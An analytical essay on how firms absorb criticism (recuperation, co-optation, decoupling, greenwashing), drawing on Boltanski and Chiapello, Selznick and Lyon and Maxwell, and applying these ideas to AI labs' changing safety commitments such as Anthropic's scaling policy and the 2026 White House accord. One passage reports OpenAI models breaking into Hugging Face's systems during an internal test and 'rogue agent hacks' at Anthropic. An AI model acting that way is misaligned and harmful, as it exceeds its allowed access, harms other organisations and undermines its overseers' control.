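# How industries absorb their critics, and what this predicts for AI labs' safety commitments

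## The question, and what AI labs have promised

A firm or industry absorbs its critics when it adopts their language, recruits some of them, or grants part of what they demand. Chemical makers, oil companies, banks, and chocolate and clothing brands have all done this, sometimes changing their practices and sometimes only how they describe themselves. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same kind of pressure. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the labs have responded with public promises about safety, some of which have already changed or lapsed.

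In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do (Anthropic, 2023). The company dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

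The complaint behind Anthropic's promise was familiar by 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic's promise took the form of a responsible scaling policy, an idea the company credited to ARC Evals (now called METR), an outside nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Critics of the industry took the promise literally. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood it to mean that if the tools advanced beyond the company's ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

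On one reading, the promise was a real commitment that Anthropic later rolled back. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to comply, and that it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. On the other reading, Anthropic had turned a complaint about AI labs into a reason to trust one of them. Its submission to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, presents the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. TIME magazine reported that the company's leaders had touted the promise for years as evidence of their responsibility, in a passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

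These readings are hard to separate because Anthropic always meant the promise to work partly through reputation. It hoped other labs would notice the policy and copy it. A promise can improve a lab's reputation and still constrain what the lab does. Whether it does both becomes clear when the promise is difficult to keep, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which it expected compliance to be hardest.

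### Why firms answer their critics

Large firms seldom ignore criticism, because customers, employees, investors and legislators may be listening to it. A firm has legitimacy when the people it depends on believe that its conduct is acceptable and that it has a right to do business. A firm that loses legitimacy can keep operating, but it is likely to pay more for staff and capital and to face stricter laws.

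Corporate social responsibility usually refers to what firms do about their effects on society and the environment beyond their legal duties, and to the reports and departments that go with it. It often takes the form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules. A voluntary commitment is a narrower term for a public promise that no law requires a firm to make and that the firm can usually rewrite on its own. Anthropic, for example, needed only to consult a trust set up to oversee its mission and get its own board's approval to change its scaling policy.

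Staff have unusual influence in AI because the labs compete for the same researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He calls the effect a "Race to the Top" and sometimes sees something similar among customers and the media. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, though the mechanism is plausible. But it depends on a lab's reputation, and a lab can become known for a practice by adopting it or by talking about it well.

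Customers give AI labs reasons both to promise safety and to avoid slowing down. When Anthropic announced its 2023 policy, it compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell anything, and in the same paragraph assured customers that it would not disrupt the products they already used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to show which was more attuned to safety concerns, but unwilling to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival.

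Both companies also wanted investors' money in 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. Companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks, so Anthropic's warning shows little more than that a lab can tell investors about catastrophic risks and still expect them to buy.

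The threat of law is the oldest of these pressures. When the Biden administration announced the first voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, it said it was also drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). A company that signs in those circumstances may hope to shape the coming law or to show that it is unnecessary. But a lab may also want the law. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A rule that bound every lab would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants such a rule, in the form of a federal statute that would mainly set minimum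 requirements and leave states free to go further.

### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI lab to test, restrict, disclose or delay its models for safety reasons. The labs have made four kinds, which differ in who receives the promise and who can object if a lab breaks it.

Companies have made many of these pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to invest in security, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. On the day of the first announcement, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of the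 pledges called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to write policies on how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act.

Those policies, called safety frameworks, are published documents in which a lab names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's scaling policy was an early example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Legislators then drew on the idea, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable models to write and publish such a framework. Having a framework is therefore no longer entirely voluntary, though much of its content still is.

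Other promises concern resources or time. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Delays became common only in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. In November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

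Anthropic slowed down twice in the months after it dropped its commitment to do so. Although observers can roughly check whether such a delay happened, they cannot count on another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made this objection to Nolan. He called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

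The most recent kind is a joint industry pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but took on no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In 2023 the White House had presented voluntary pledges as a step towards legislation. The 2026 text leaves room for later laws, but Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, with self-regulation as the policy itself.

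### Who the critics are, and what they want

The labs' critics want different things, and a concession to one group may do nothing for another.

AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led the campaign to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had joined it with a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A lab can support building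 these tools while it trains its next model. Team Human, a public movement described in Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

A second group cares more about enforcement than speed and wants binding law. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Several people Transformer interviewed in 2024 thought voluntary commitments were a good first step, because companies can adopt them faster than legislatures can act and lawmakers can see how a policy works before writing it into law. This view is compatible with the demand for binding law only if legislation follows.

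Critics of present harms seek redress for things that have already happened. They include writers and artists whose work went into training data, civil rights groups concerned with biased automated decisions, and people who live beside new data centres. Anthropic's promise to pause did little for them, because a lab could have kept it without compensating anyone. The 2023 policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company left bias and misinformation to other parts of its work.

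The last group objects to the concentration of power in a few companies and in the governments that deal with them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has long made this argument. Employees raise a related worry about military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signatories accused US officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits. Safety rules can add to the concern about concentrated power. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to settle how the government would handle frontier models. The resulting rulebook stayed private, which displeased smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

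### Three outcomes of criticism

Criticism sometimes leads to reform, meaning that the firm changes what it does in the way its critics asked and the change outlasts the publicity. Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons may be an example. The company built them to comply with its own policy, and when it dropped the promise to pause, it committed to maintaining or improving them.

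Partial reform that ends the pressure is harder to judge because the concession is real. The firm grants the easier part of a demand, campaigners and legislators turn to something else, and the firm never grants the harder part. Recognising this outcome requires following what happens to that harder part. The 2026 accord could go this way. After the signing, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". If Sacks's view prevails, outside audits will have replaced law. It had not prevailed two months later, when Lotz found that calls for new restrictions were growing.

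In the remaining outcome, the firm keeps its old conduct but describes it in its critics' terms. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, came close to making this charge in 2024 when he told Transformer that the labs had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much follow-through. Companies announced that they had red-teamed their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find faults, but he explained that the public didn't know what they had tested for or what they had found. The charge is hard to prove because outsiders can't tell from such an announcement whether the test was thorough.

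A single commitment can also move between these outcomes. In May 2025, with the new safeguards in place, Anthropic's promise to pause looked like part of a reform. From February 2026 it looked more like partial reform, since the company kept the filters but dropped its duty to pause. By November the company was delaying its next model without any such duty, which was a reason to reconsider any judgment made in the spring.

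## Recuperation and co-optation: two ways of absorbing criticism

Two terms from sociology help distinguish the ways organisations absorb criticism. Recuperation happens when people turn a criticism into a justification for the thing it attacked, so that the criticism loses its force. Co-optation happens when an organisation brings critics into its leadership or decision-making to avert a threat. Either can happen without the other, since a firm can recuperate a criticism made by people it has never met, or co-opt a critic by offering a committee seat and then ignore the critic's advice.

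In everyday French, *récupération* means salvage. The Situationist International, a small group of artists and revolutionary writers founded in 1957 around Guy Debord, gave the word its political sense. Its members used it to describe how radical ideas and works of art return to circulation as harmless opinions or goods for sale, as when an advertiser prints a revolutionary slogan. They expected this to happen to their own work, and they practised the reverse by giving comic strips and advertisements subversive captions. After the student revolt and general strike of May 1968, the word became a common accusation on the French left.

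The sociologist Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, who taught at a business school, built a theory around recuperation in their 1999 book *The New Spirit of Capitalism*. The Situationists had used the word as a warning. Boltanski and Chiapello wanted to explain how employers regained control of French workplaces after 1968, and they came to think that the critics had unintentionally helped. In *Luc Boltanski and His Critics*, Susen (2014) summarises an essay by Bridget Fowler, who calls this the "unexpected recuperation" of themes from the revolt.

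### Why employers need a justification

*The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2002), an article summarising the book of the same name, begins by contrasting two periods in France. From 1968 to 1978, unions were strong, social movements were large and the division of income was shifting in favour of wage-earners. From 1985 to 1995, strikes were rare, jobs were less secure and the division of income again favoured owners. Boltanski and Chiapello wanted to know why so much had changed with so little resistance.

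Their answer begins with motivation. Most employees will never own what they produce or make much profit from it, yet firms need them, especially managers, to work willingly. Pay and the threat of dismissal do not secure that willingness, so people need reasons to think the work is worthwhile. The authors call these reasons the "spirit of capitalism", a phrase from the sociologist Max Weber. A convincing set of reasons offers people something exciting, some security for themselves and their children, and an explanation of why the arrangement is fair. Between about 1940 and 1970, for example, large companies offered careers, promotion on merit and long-term employment, while the welfare state provided further security.

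The pursuit of profit has no moral principle of its own, so firms have to find their justification elsewhere. Critics are a good source because they attack firms in the name of some value, such as equality or freedom. Employers who adopt part of that value gain a new justification for what they do, but they also accept a constraint, because employees can now complain when the firm falls short of that value. Boltanski and Chiapello insist on this constraint, arguing that people who take the justification seriously will not regard every profit as legitimate.

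This account often describes capitalism as if it looked for enemies and learned from them itself. The actors in this history are employers, employers' associations, consultants and union officials, and the claims are easier to check when they are stated as claims about what these actors did.

### The social and the artistic critique

Boltanski and Chiapello divide the criticism of capitalism since the nineteenth century into two traditions. The social critique is directed at inequality, poverty, exploitation and selfishness, and has come mainly from the labour movement. The artistic critique began in small circles of artists and intellectuals. Its proponents object to factory discipline, standardised goods and the tendency to put a price on everything, and they demand autonomy and authenticity.

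Both the artistic and the social critique were strong in France in 1968. The number of students had grown fast, and engineers and technicians had become more important to production, so the artistic critique found a far larger audience. Inside firms it became demands for self-management, which the CFDT union voiced on behalf of many technicians and executives. The CGT, a union close to the Communist Party and dominated by skilled workers, pressed the traditional social demands. An employer could satisfy one set of demands without the other, for instance by letting staff organise their own work while making their jobs less secure.

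### Tests, and how firms get round them

The theory's main technical term is the "test" (*épreuve*), a procedure or contest that settles what people are worth and what they receive. Examinations, job interviews, pay negotiations and market competition are all tests. In a test of strength, people may use whatever works. A legitimate test specifies which strength counts and excludes the others, so a minister's cousin should not become chief of staff because of the family connection. Most real tests fall somewhere between the two. For example, a school examination may officially measure Latin while favouring children from better-off families.

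Radical critics of a test want to abolish it, while corrective critics accept its purpose but say that it is unfair by its own standard. This makes corrective critics hard for the people who run the test to ignore. Those people can bring evidence that the critics are wrong, or they can tighten the test, for example by removing candidates' names from an examination, which takes away the advantage some candidates had from being recognised.

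Companies can also bypass the test, which Boltanski and Chiapello call displacement. Suppose unions keep demanding a larger share of revenue for wages, and each round of negotiation becomes more expensive for a company. The company can move production to a region where labour is cheap and labour law is weak. It has not refuted the unions or broken an agreement with them. Negotiations continue, but they now settle the pay of fewer people. Boltanski and Chiapello argue that companies can also bypass environmental law, or drop formal recruitment tests and select people by other means.

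Displacements tend to be small, local and scattered, so critics are slow to notice that they form a pattern. Critics also have to work out what the new tests are before they can say what is unfair about them. If they succeed, new rules may follow. The people who gained from a displacement may also want rules, because they want others to see their success as deserved. On this account, neither side is therefore likely to win a final victory.

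They argue that employers in France tried two ways out of the crisis. From about 1968 to 1973, employers rejected most of the demands for autonomy and negotiated with the unions over pay and security. This was expensive and did not restore order in the factories. Around 1975, with profits lower after the first oil crisis, employers began to listen to the artistic critique. They introduced autonomous teams and flexible schedules. They also broke large companies into smaller units linked by contracts, and used more subcontractors and temporary workers.

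The unions had organised around the large integrated firm and did not know how to respond. Many supporters of the artistic critique were satisfied with the new arrangements, and some joined the governing elite after the Socialists' victory in 1981. Budgen, reviewing the book in *A New Spirit of Capitalism*, adds that the challenge had also reached younger managers, some of whom had absorbed the "spirit of 68".

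### The evidence from management texts

To show that the justification had changed, Boltanski and Chiapello compared a set of French-language management texts from 1959 to 1969 with another from 1989 to 1994. Each set had about 50 texts and 500 pages. Consultants wrote most of the texts, and some were translated from American works.

The first reading of the texts covered the problems they raised and the solutions they proposed. In the 1960s, writers worried about dissatisfied managers and the size of firms. They recommended decentralisation, promotion on merit and management by objectives, and condemned nepotism. By the 1990s, writers objected to hierarchy itself. They recommended networks, temporary projects and coaches in place of bosses, and some criticised the separation of private and working life that the 1960s writers had valued.

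The authors then used software to count words belonging to seven "logics", each a different standard for judging people and conduct.

| Logic | What it values | 1959–69 | 1989–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | efficiency | 6,764 | 4,972 |
| Domestic | loyalty, personal rank | 2,033 | 1,404 |
| Market | competitive success | 1,841 | 2,207 |
| Civic | the collective will | 1,216 | 793 |
| Network | mobility, contacts | 1,114 | 3,996 |
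| Inspirational | creativity | 774 | 1,366 |
| Renown | public esteem | 479 | 768 |

The network vocabulary rose from about 8% of the counted words to about 26%. Part of that rise comes from the method. Boltanski had described the other six logics with Laurent Thévenot in 1991, but he and Chiapello devised the network logic because the 1990s texts did not fit those six. Words chosen to capture what was new in a set of texts are likely to be common in it. This problem does not affect the changes in the other six vocabularies. The civic vocabulary, which concerns collective interests, fell by about a third.

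The counts of inspirational vocabulary show that the advice to managers changed, but not whether its writers took the new values from the critics of 1968. In a pair of later reflections on *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2018), Chiapello writes that readers who equate the artistic critique with the inspirational logic, or the social critique with the civic one, have misunderstood both.

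Management advice is also not a record of what firms did. Boltanski and Chiapello estimate that the arrangements praised in the 1990s texts affected around 20% of French establishments, including the largest, and they argue that large firms matter more than their number suggests. In place of a job for life, the 1990s texts promised "employability", the skills and reputation that would get a person onto the next project, but Boltanski and Chiapello found hardly any methods in them for assessing whether an employee's employability was rising or falling. The 1960s texts, by contrast, gave detailed methods for recruiting, evaluating and developing managers.

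### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, described the absorption of people half a century earlier. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency had powerful potential opponents there, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions. Selznick defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

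Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In the formal kind, an organisation publicly gives outsiders a role because it needs legitimacy or help with administration. The outsiders appear to share power and take on some of the responsibility for the results, but insiders still make the decisions. The Authority did this with the local farmers' associations that helped carry out its programmes.

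In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power, usually without saying so, with people strong enough to harm it. The Authority left its farm programme largely to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for better-off farmers. These allies defended the Authority politically and in return gained influence over its policy. The Authority retreated from plans to keep land around its reservoirs in public hands, and it sided with its allies against other federal farm agencies.

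Selznick's case complicates the usual advice to critics to refuse a symbolic seat and hold out for real power. The Authority gave real power to the groups that could threaten it, which did not include tenant farmers or Black farmers. Later writers disagree about co-optation. Betz saw it as a way to keep an organisation stable and direct popular feeling towards the democratic development of a region. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) calls it a "pernicious" method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve their own. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination".

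Selznick's distinction is easier to check against evidence than the idea of recuperation. An observer can find out who sits on a committee, whether its members can block a decision and which decisions changed after they joined. Unacknowledged influence is harder to trace, but it should also have visible effects on policy.

### Three cases

*A firm hires its critic.* Some participants in the 1968 movement became consultants. According to Boltanski and Chiapello, they and a number of sociologists persuaded employers' organisations that the unrest was a revolt against outdated working conditions and forms of authority. Employers then reorganised work accordingly, so the consultants had more influence than members of a powerless committee. They had less power than Selznick's farm interests, because employers could choose which advice to follow and had little to fear from an adviser they dropped.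 Recuperation describes the case better than co-optation, because criticism of hierarchy became a reason to work for firms that claimed to be less hierarchical.

In the later 1970s employers' organisations adopted their critics' slogan, "improve working conditions". Some employees did gain more control over their work. But the phrase was broad enough to cover pay and job security too, and employers had stopped making concessions on those. Firms recuperated the criticism by meeting the part of the demand that suited them while using the name of the whole. This was not co-optation, because adopting a slogan doesn't require any critic to join anything. If employers had changed only their language, it would have been decoupling, a gap between policy and practice.

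A firm can grant a demand in full. The closest French example is the settlement of 1968 to 1973. Unions wanted higher pay at the bottom and more secure jobs, and national agreements provided both. Workers who asked for a higher minimum wage and received it had won something, and neither recuperation nor co-optation describes that result. Strikes and disruption continued anyway. The settlement later protected fewer workers, as firms moved work to subcontractors and temporary staff. To judge a concession of this kind, an observer has to keep checking how many people it still covers.

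### Objections

Someone determined to find recuperation could find it however employers respond to a demand. If employers refuse, they are defending their privileges. If they grant part of it, they are buying off the critics, and if they grant all of it, they have left the critics with nothing to say. Nothing a firm did would then count against the thesis. Chiapello comes close to conceding this in Boltanski and Chiapello, where she writes that the model assumes a successful critique is one "recuperated and thereby disarmed". If that is true by definition, the term "recuperation" cannot help anyone distinguish reform from a substitute for it.

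The book itself is less absolute. Spinuzzi (2018), in reading notes on it, distinguishes between addressing a criticism and defanging it, and reads the book as mainly describing defanging. But he also quotes its axiom that critique can, in certain conditions, help to change capitalism itself "and not merely" its spirit. It is hard to say in advance what would count as such a change.

The idea of a test offers a way to do so. When employers tighten a test, people who relied on an unfair advantage should do worse in it. When they bypass it, the test may look as strict as ever but decide fewer outcomes. An observer can look for the first effect in, for example, who passes an examination after it becomes anonymous, and for the second in the share of a workforce that a pay agreement covers. Writing down the critics' demand and what it would cost the firm to meet it, before the firm responds, makes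 it harder for the observer to fit the verdict to the response.

The framework can also show where a justification falls short. *Is corporate social responsibility a new spirit of capitalism?* applied it to management books on corporate social responsibility and found that they had the core features of a spirit of capitalism, but neglected the individual security and tangible rewards of the workers who were supposed to put the ideas into practice. The study did not test the more contentious claim that firms take up criticism in order to disarm it.

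Budgen concentrates on the evidence. The sample was fairly small, and the study did not separate translated texts from French ones or say how widely any of them sold. Executives may have believed what they read, but Budgen sees no strong evidence that workers did. He also points out that deregulated finance, flexible production and global trade spread well beyond France, and suspects that the study gives May 1968 too much weight. This seems to me his most damaging point, because falling profits and foreign competition could have pushed employers towards flexible work whatever the students had demanded.

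Boltanski and Chiapello had anticipated some of this. They did not claim that the French case held everywhere, and they expected Britain, after Margaret Thatcher's governments, to develop a more market-oriented model than France. They also said that research as detailed as theirs would take too much time and money to carry out across a continent. Comparing only France and Britain would be a smaller task and could help show how much the artistic critique contributed. Darmon (2011), in *No 'new spirit'?*, questions the premise that employers need a new justification. Darmon draws on Weber for a different account in which people come to fit the economic system through "pure adaptation". If that account is right, changes in management writing may have little effect on why people work.

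Another objection is that some of the absorbed demands were real gains. Boltanski and Chiapello call the achievements of the liberation movement superficial and say that its former supporters had become insensitive to this. A technician who wanted and got more control over the working day might reasonably disagree. Their argument is stronger when they point to the rising inequality and insecurity of the same years, but these often hurt other people. Those who made the artistic critique and those who lost secure jobs would therefore judge its success differently.

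### The authors' later replies

In the 2018 reflections, Boltanski separates work from other parts of life. He maintains that the reaction to 1968 led to greater exploitation in the workplace, through reorganised firms and mass unemployment. Elsewhere, feminist movements and the demand for autonomy won new legal freedoms, which he describes as fragile and still contested. This is a substantial qualification, because the same wave of protest could end in recuperation in one area and lasting reform in another. The contrast also suggests that law made some difference, though Boltanski does not test that explanation.

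Chiapello accepts that the book paid too little attention to the state. Governments do more than mediate between firms and critics, because they write employment law, set accounting rules and depend on taxes from profits. She also came to think that two critiques were too few, and added a conservative and an ecological one. The ecological critique had been prominent in the 1970s, and she found it especially active in business in the early 2000s, through the corporate social responsibility movement. With Nicolas Berland, she extended the study of criticism of capitalism back to budgeting methods and social reformers in France in the 1930s and 1950s (Berland and Chiapello (2009), in *Criticisms of capitalism budgeting and the double enrolment*).

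Other critics complained that the book viewed firms from too great a distance. In response, Chiapello studied management tools such as accounting standards and performance measures, which put general ideas into daily practice. This shift is useful to outside observers because a firm's measures and procedures are closer to its conduct than its slogans are. Until 2013 she also taught managers at her business school the main criticisms of capitalism, hoping to make them "agents of recuperation" who would carry some of those criticisms into their firms.

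The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 made her less hopeful. For a time she thought it might force a serious discussion of alternatives, but by 2009 a change of model was out of the question. Critics were too weak to get their demands considered. Her working hypothesis is that financial ideas and instruments now shape how people define social and environmental problems, so that reforms often strengthen the power of finance even when they are adopted.

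## Decoupling and greenwashing: the gap between promise and practice

Employers who adopt their critics' demands as policy do not always carry them out. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) traces the idea to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company without a safety department looks negligent whatever its accident rate, so managers set one up and the company gains legitimacy.

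The procedures outsiders expect may not suit a company's daily work. A company that followed them all closely might become slow and expensive, while one that openly rejected them would lose support. Meyer and Rowan thought managers usually avoid this choice by keeping the official structure, letting staff work in their own way and discouraging close inspection. Boards and accrediting bodies often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value. Nobody has to be dishonest for this decoupling to happen, and staff who believe in the official structure may work harder to get good results.

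### Policies that firms ignore and policies that fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. They consider means–ends decoupling the more common and consequential form today, because organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say.

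Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies faced pressure to show that they controlled their managers. One accepted way was to announce a programme to buy back their own shares, which returns cash to shareholders instead of leaving it for managers to spend. Some companies bought the shares, but others adopted a programme and largely did not carry it out.

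The Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance dams, mines and power stations, may be a case of means–ends decoupling. Banks that sign promise to assess the social and environmental risks of these projects. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, quote a campaign group's complaint about a bank that had financed 20 projects and declined 66 others. The group said no one knew whether these decisions had improved any environmental or social outcome, which could be true even if the bank had followed every step of the standard.

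The Equator case can only be called a possible instance of means–ends decoupling, and this uncertainty is typical. An observer can check whether a company carried out a buyback by comparing the announcement with the number of shares it bought, but checking whether a risk assessment protected a river requires knowing what would have happened to the river without it. Wijen calls a field opaque when outsiders struggle to see what firms do, to connect it with results and to measure those results. The studies he cites on voluntary sustainability standards illustrate the difficulty, as some found a positive effect, others a modest one, and others no effect or a negative one.

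Wijen also argues that fixing one form of decoupling can make the other worse. Standard-setters who suspect cheating tend to write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Such rules are easy to check but fit varied circumstances badly. A rule that suits a dam in a wet valley may be useless for a mine in a desert, yet staff whose pay depends on compliance will apply it in both places. He thinks standard-setters can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. They can, for instance, persuade firms to adopt the goal as their own and allow local versions of the rules. A clean compliance record is therefore good evidence that a firm has followed its policy, but weak evidence that the policy works.

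### What counts as greenwashing

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm's environmental conduct look better than it is. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define it more narrowly as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad news, which leaves the public with too favourable an impression even if every published statement is true. Their example is Royal Caribbean, a cruise company that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

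A US government programme for reporting greenhouse gases let electric utilities choose between reporting on the whole company and reporting on single projects. From 1995 to 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same years.

Lying goes further than selective disclosure because the firm publishes something false, as Volkswagen did when it manipulated its diesel emissions data. A firm fails honestly when it tries to meet a target, misses it and reports the miss. Other firms withhold their good results along with their bad ones, and some now do so because they fear accusations of greenwashing. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, call this greenhushing. They also point out that the usual definitions of greenwashing imply intent, although many misleading claims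 come from companies that made a mistake while trying to follow reporting standards. Outsiders can seldom establish intent, but they can often find out what a firm left out.

Estimates of how common greenwashing is depend heavily on who does the counting. Calamai and colleagues report that Australia's competition regulator reviewed 247 businesses in 2022 and judged 57% to have made misleading environmental claims. An international network of consumer agencies reviewed about 500 websites and put the share at 40%. Reviews like these are quick screenings, and the companies had no chance to contest the findings at a trial. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases in the 61 works they surveyed, so researchers who train software to detect greenwashing have been testing it on substitutes such as vague wording.

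Critics of technology companies later coined similar terms. "Ethics washing", which spread around 2018 and 2019, means publishing ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped write as a member of an expert group. "Safetywashing", which AI safety researchers were using by 2022, means presenting other work as progress on safety. Some have since applied it to safety benchmarks that mostly track a model's general ability. Neither term has a definition as exact as Lyon and Maxwell's, and people often use them to accuse a company of bad motives without specifying what it withheld.

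### Why a penalty can make a firm say less

Lyon and Maxwell built their definition into an economic model. A company has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. Investors know how likely success is but don't know the results. The manager may learn each result before they do and wants to raise the share price in the meantime. The manager can withhold a result but can't falsify one, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes.

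The model turns on a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Publishing only the success is greenwash. An activist group may then investigate, prove the omission and punish the company, for instance by organising a boycott. Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty with the most that greenwash could gain:

η = αP / (u − d)

Here α is the probability that activists detect and punish the greenwash, P is the company's loss from the punishment, and u and d are the values of a success and a failure. The manager always greenwashes if η is 0 and never does if η is 1 or more, but in the second case must still choose between publishing both results and publishing nothing. Activists in the model don't punish silence, because a silent company has made no claim.

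To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the manager has an even chance of learning each result early. The table gives the total value investors would put on the two activities if they correctly anticipate how such a manager behaves.

| Chance of success | Publish the success only (no penalty) | Publish both | Publish nothing | Choice under a heavy penalty |
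|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Nothing |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | Both |

Both companies greenwash when there is no penalty. Under a heavy penalty, the company with good prospects discloses nothing. Investors then assume that its manager probably hasn't learned the results yet, and they keep expecting successes. Admitting a failure would lower their estimate by more than reporting a success would raise it. Investors already expect failures from the company with poor prospects, so it gains a good deal from proving a success and loses little by admitting a failure.

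Under a heavy penalty, the dividing line is a chance of success of 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the probability that the manager knows each result. In this example, the line is at two thirds. It rises with θ because investors stop believing that a silent manager is merely uninformed. Lyon and Maxwell therefore recommend that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which include procedures for measuring a company's own environmental effects. Managers in the model have no reason to install one because they could then no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

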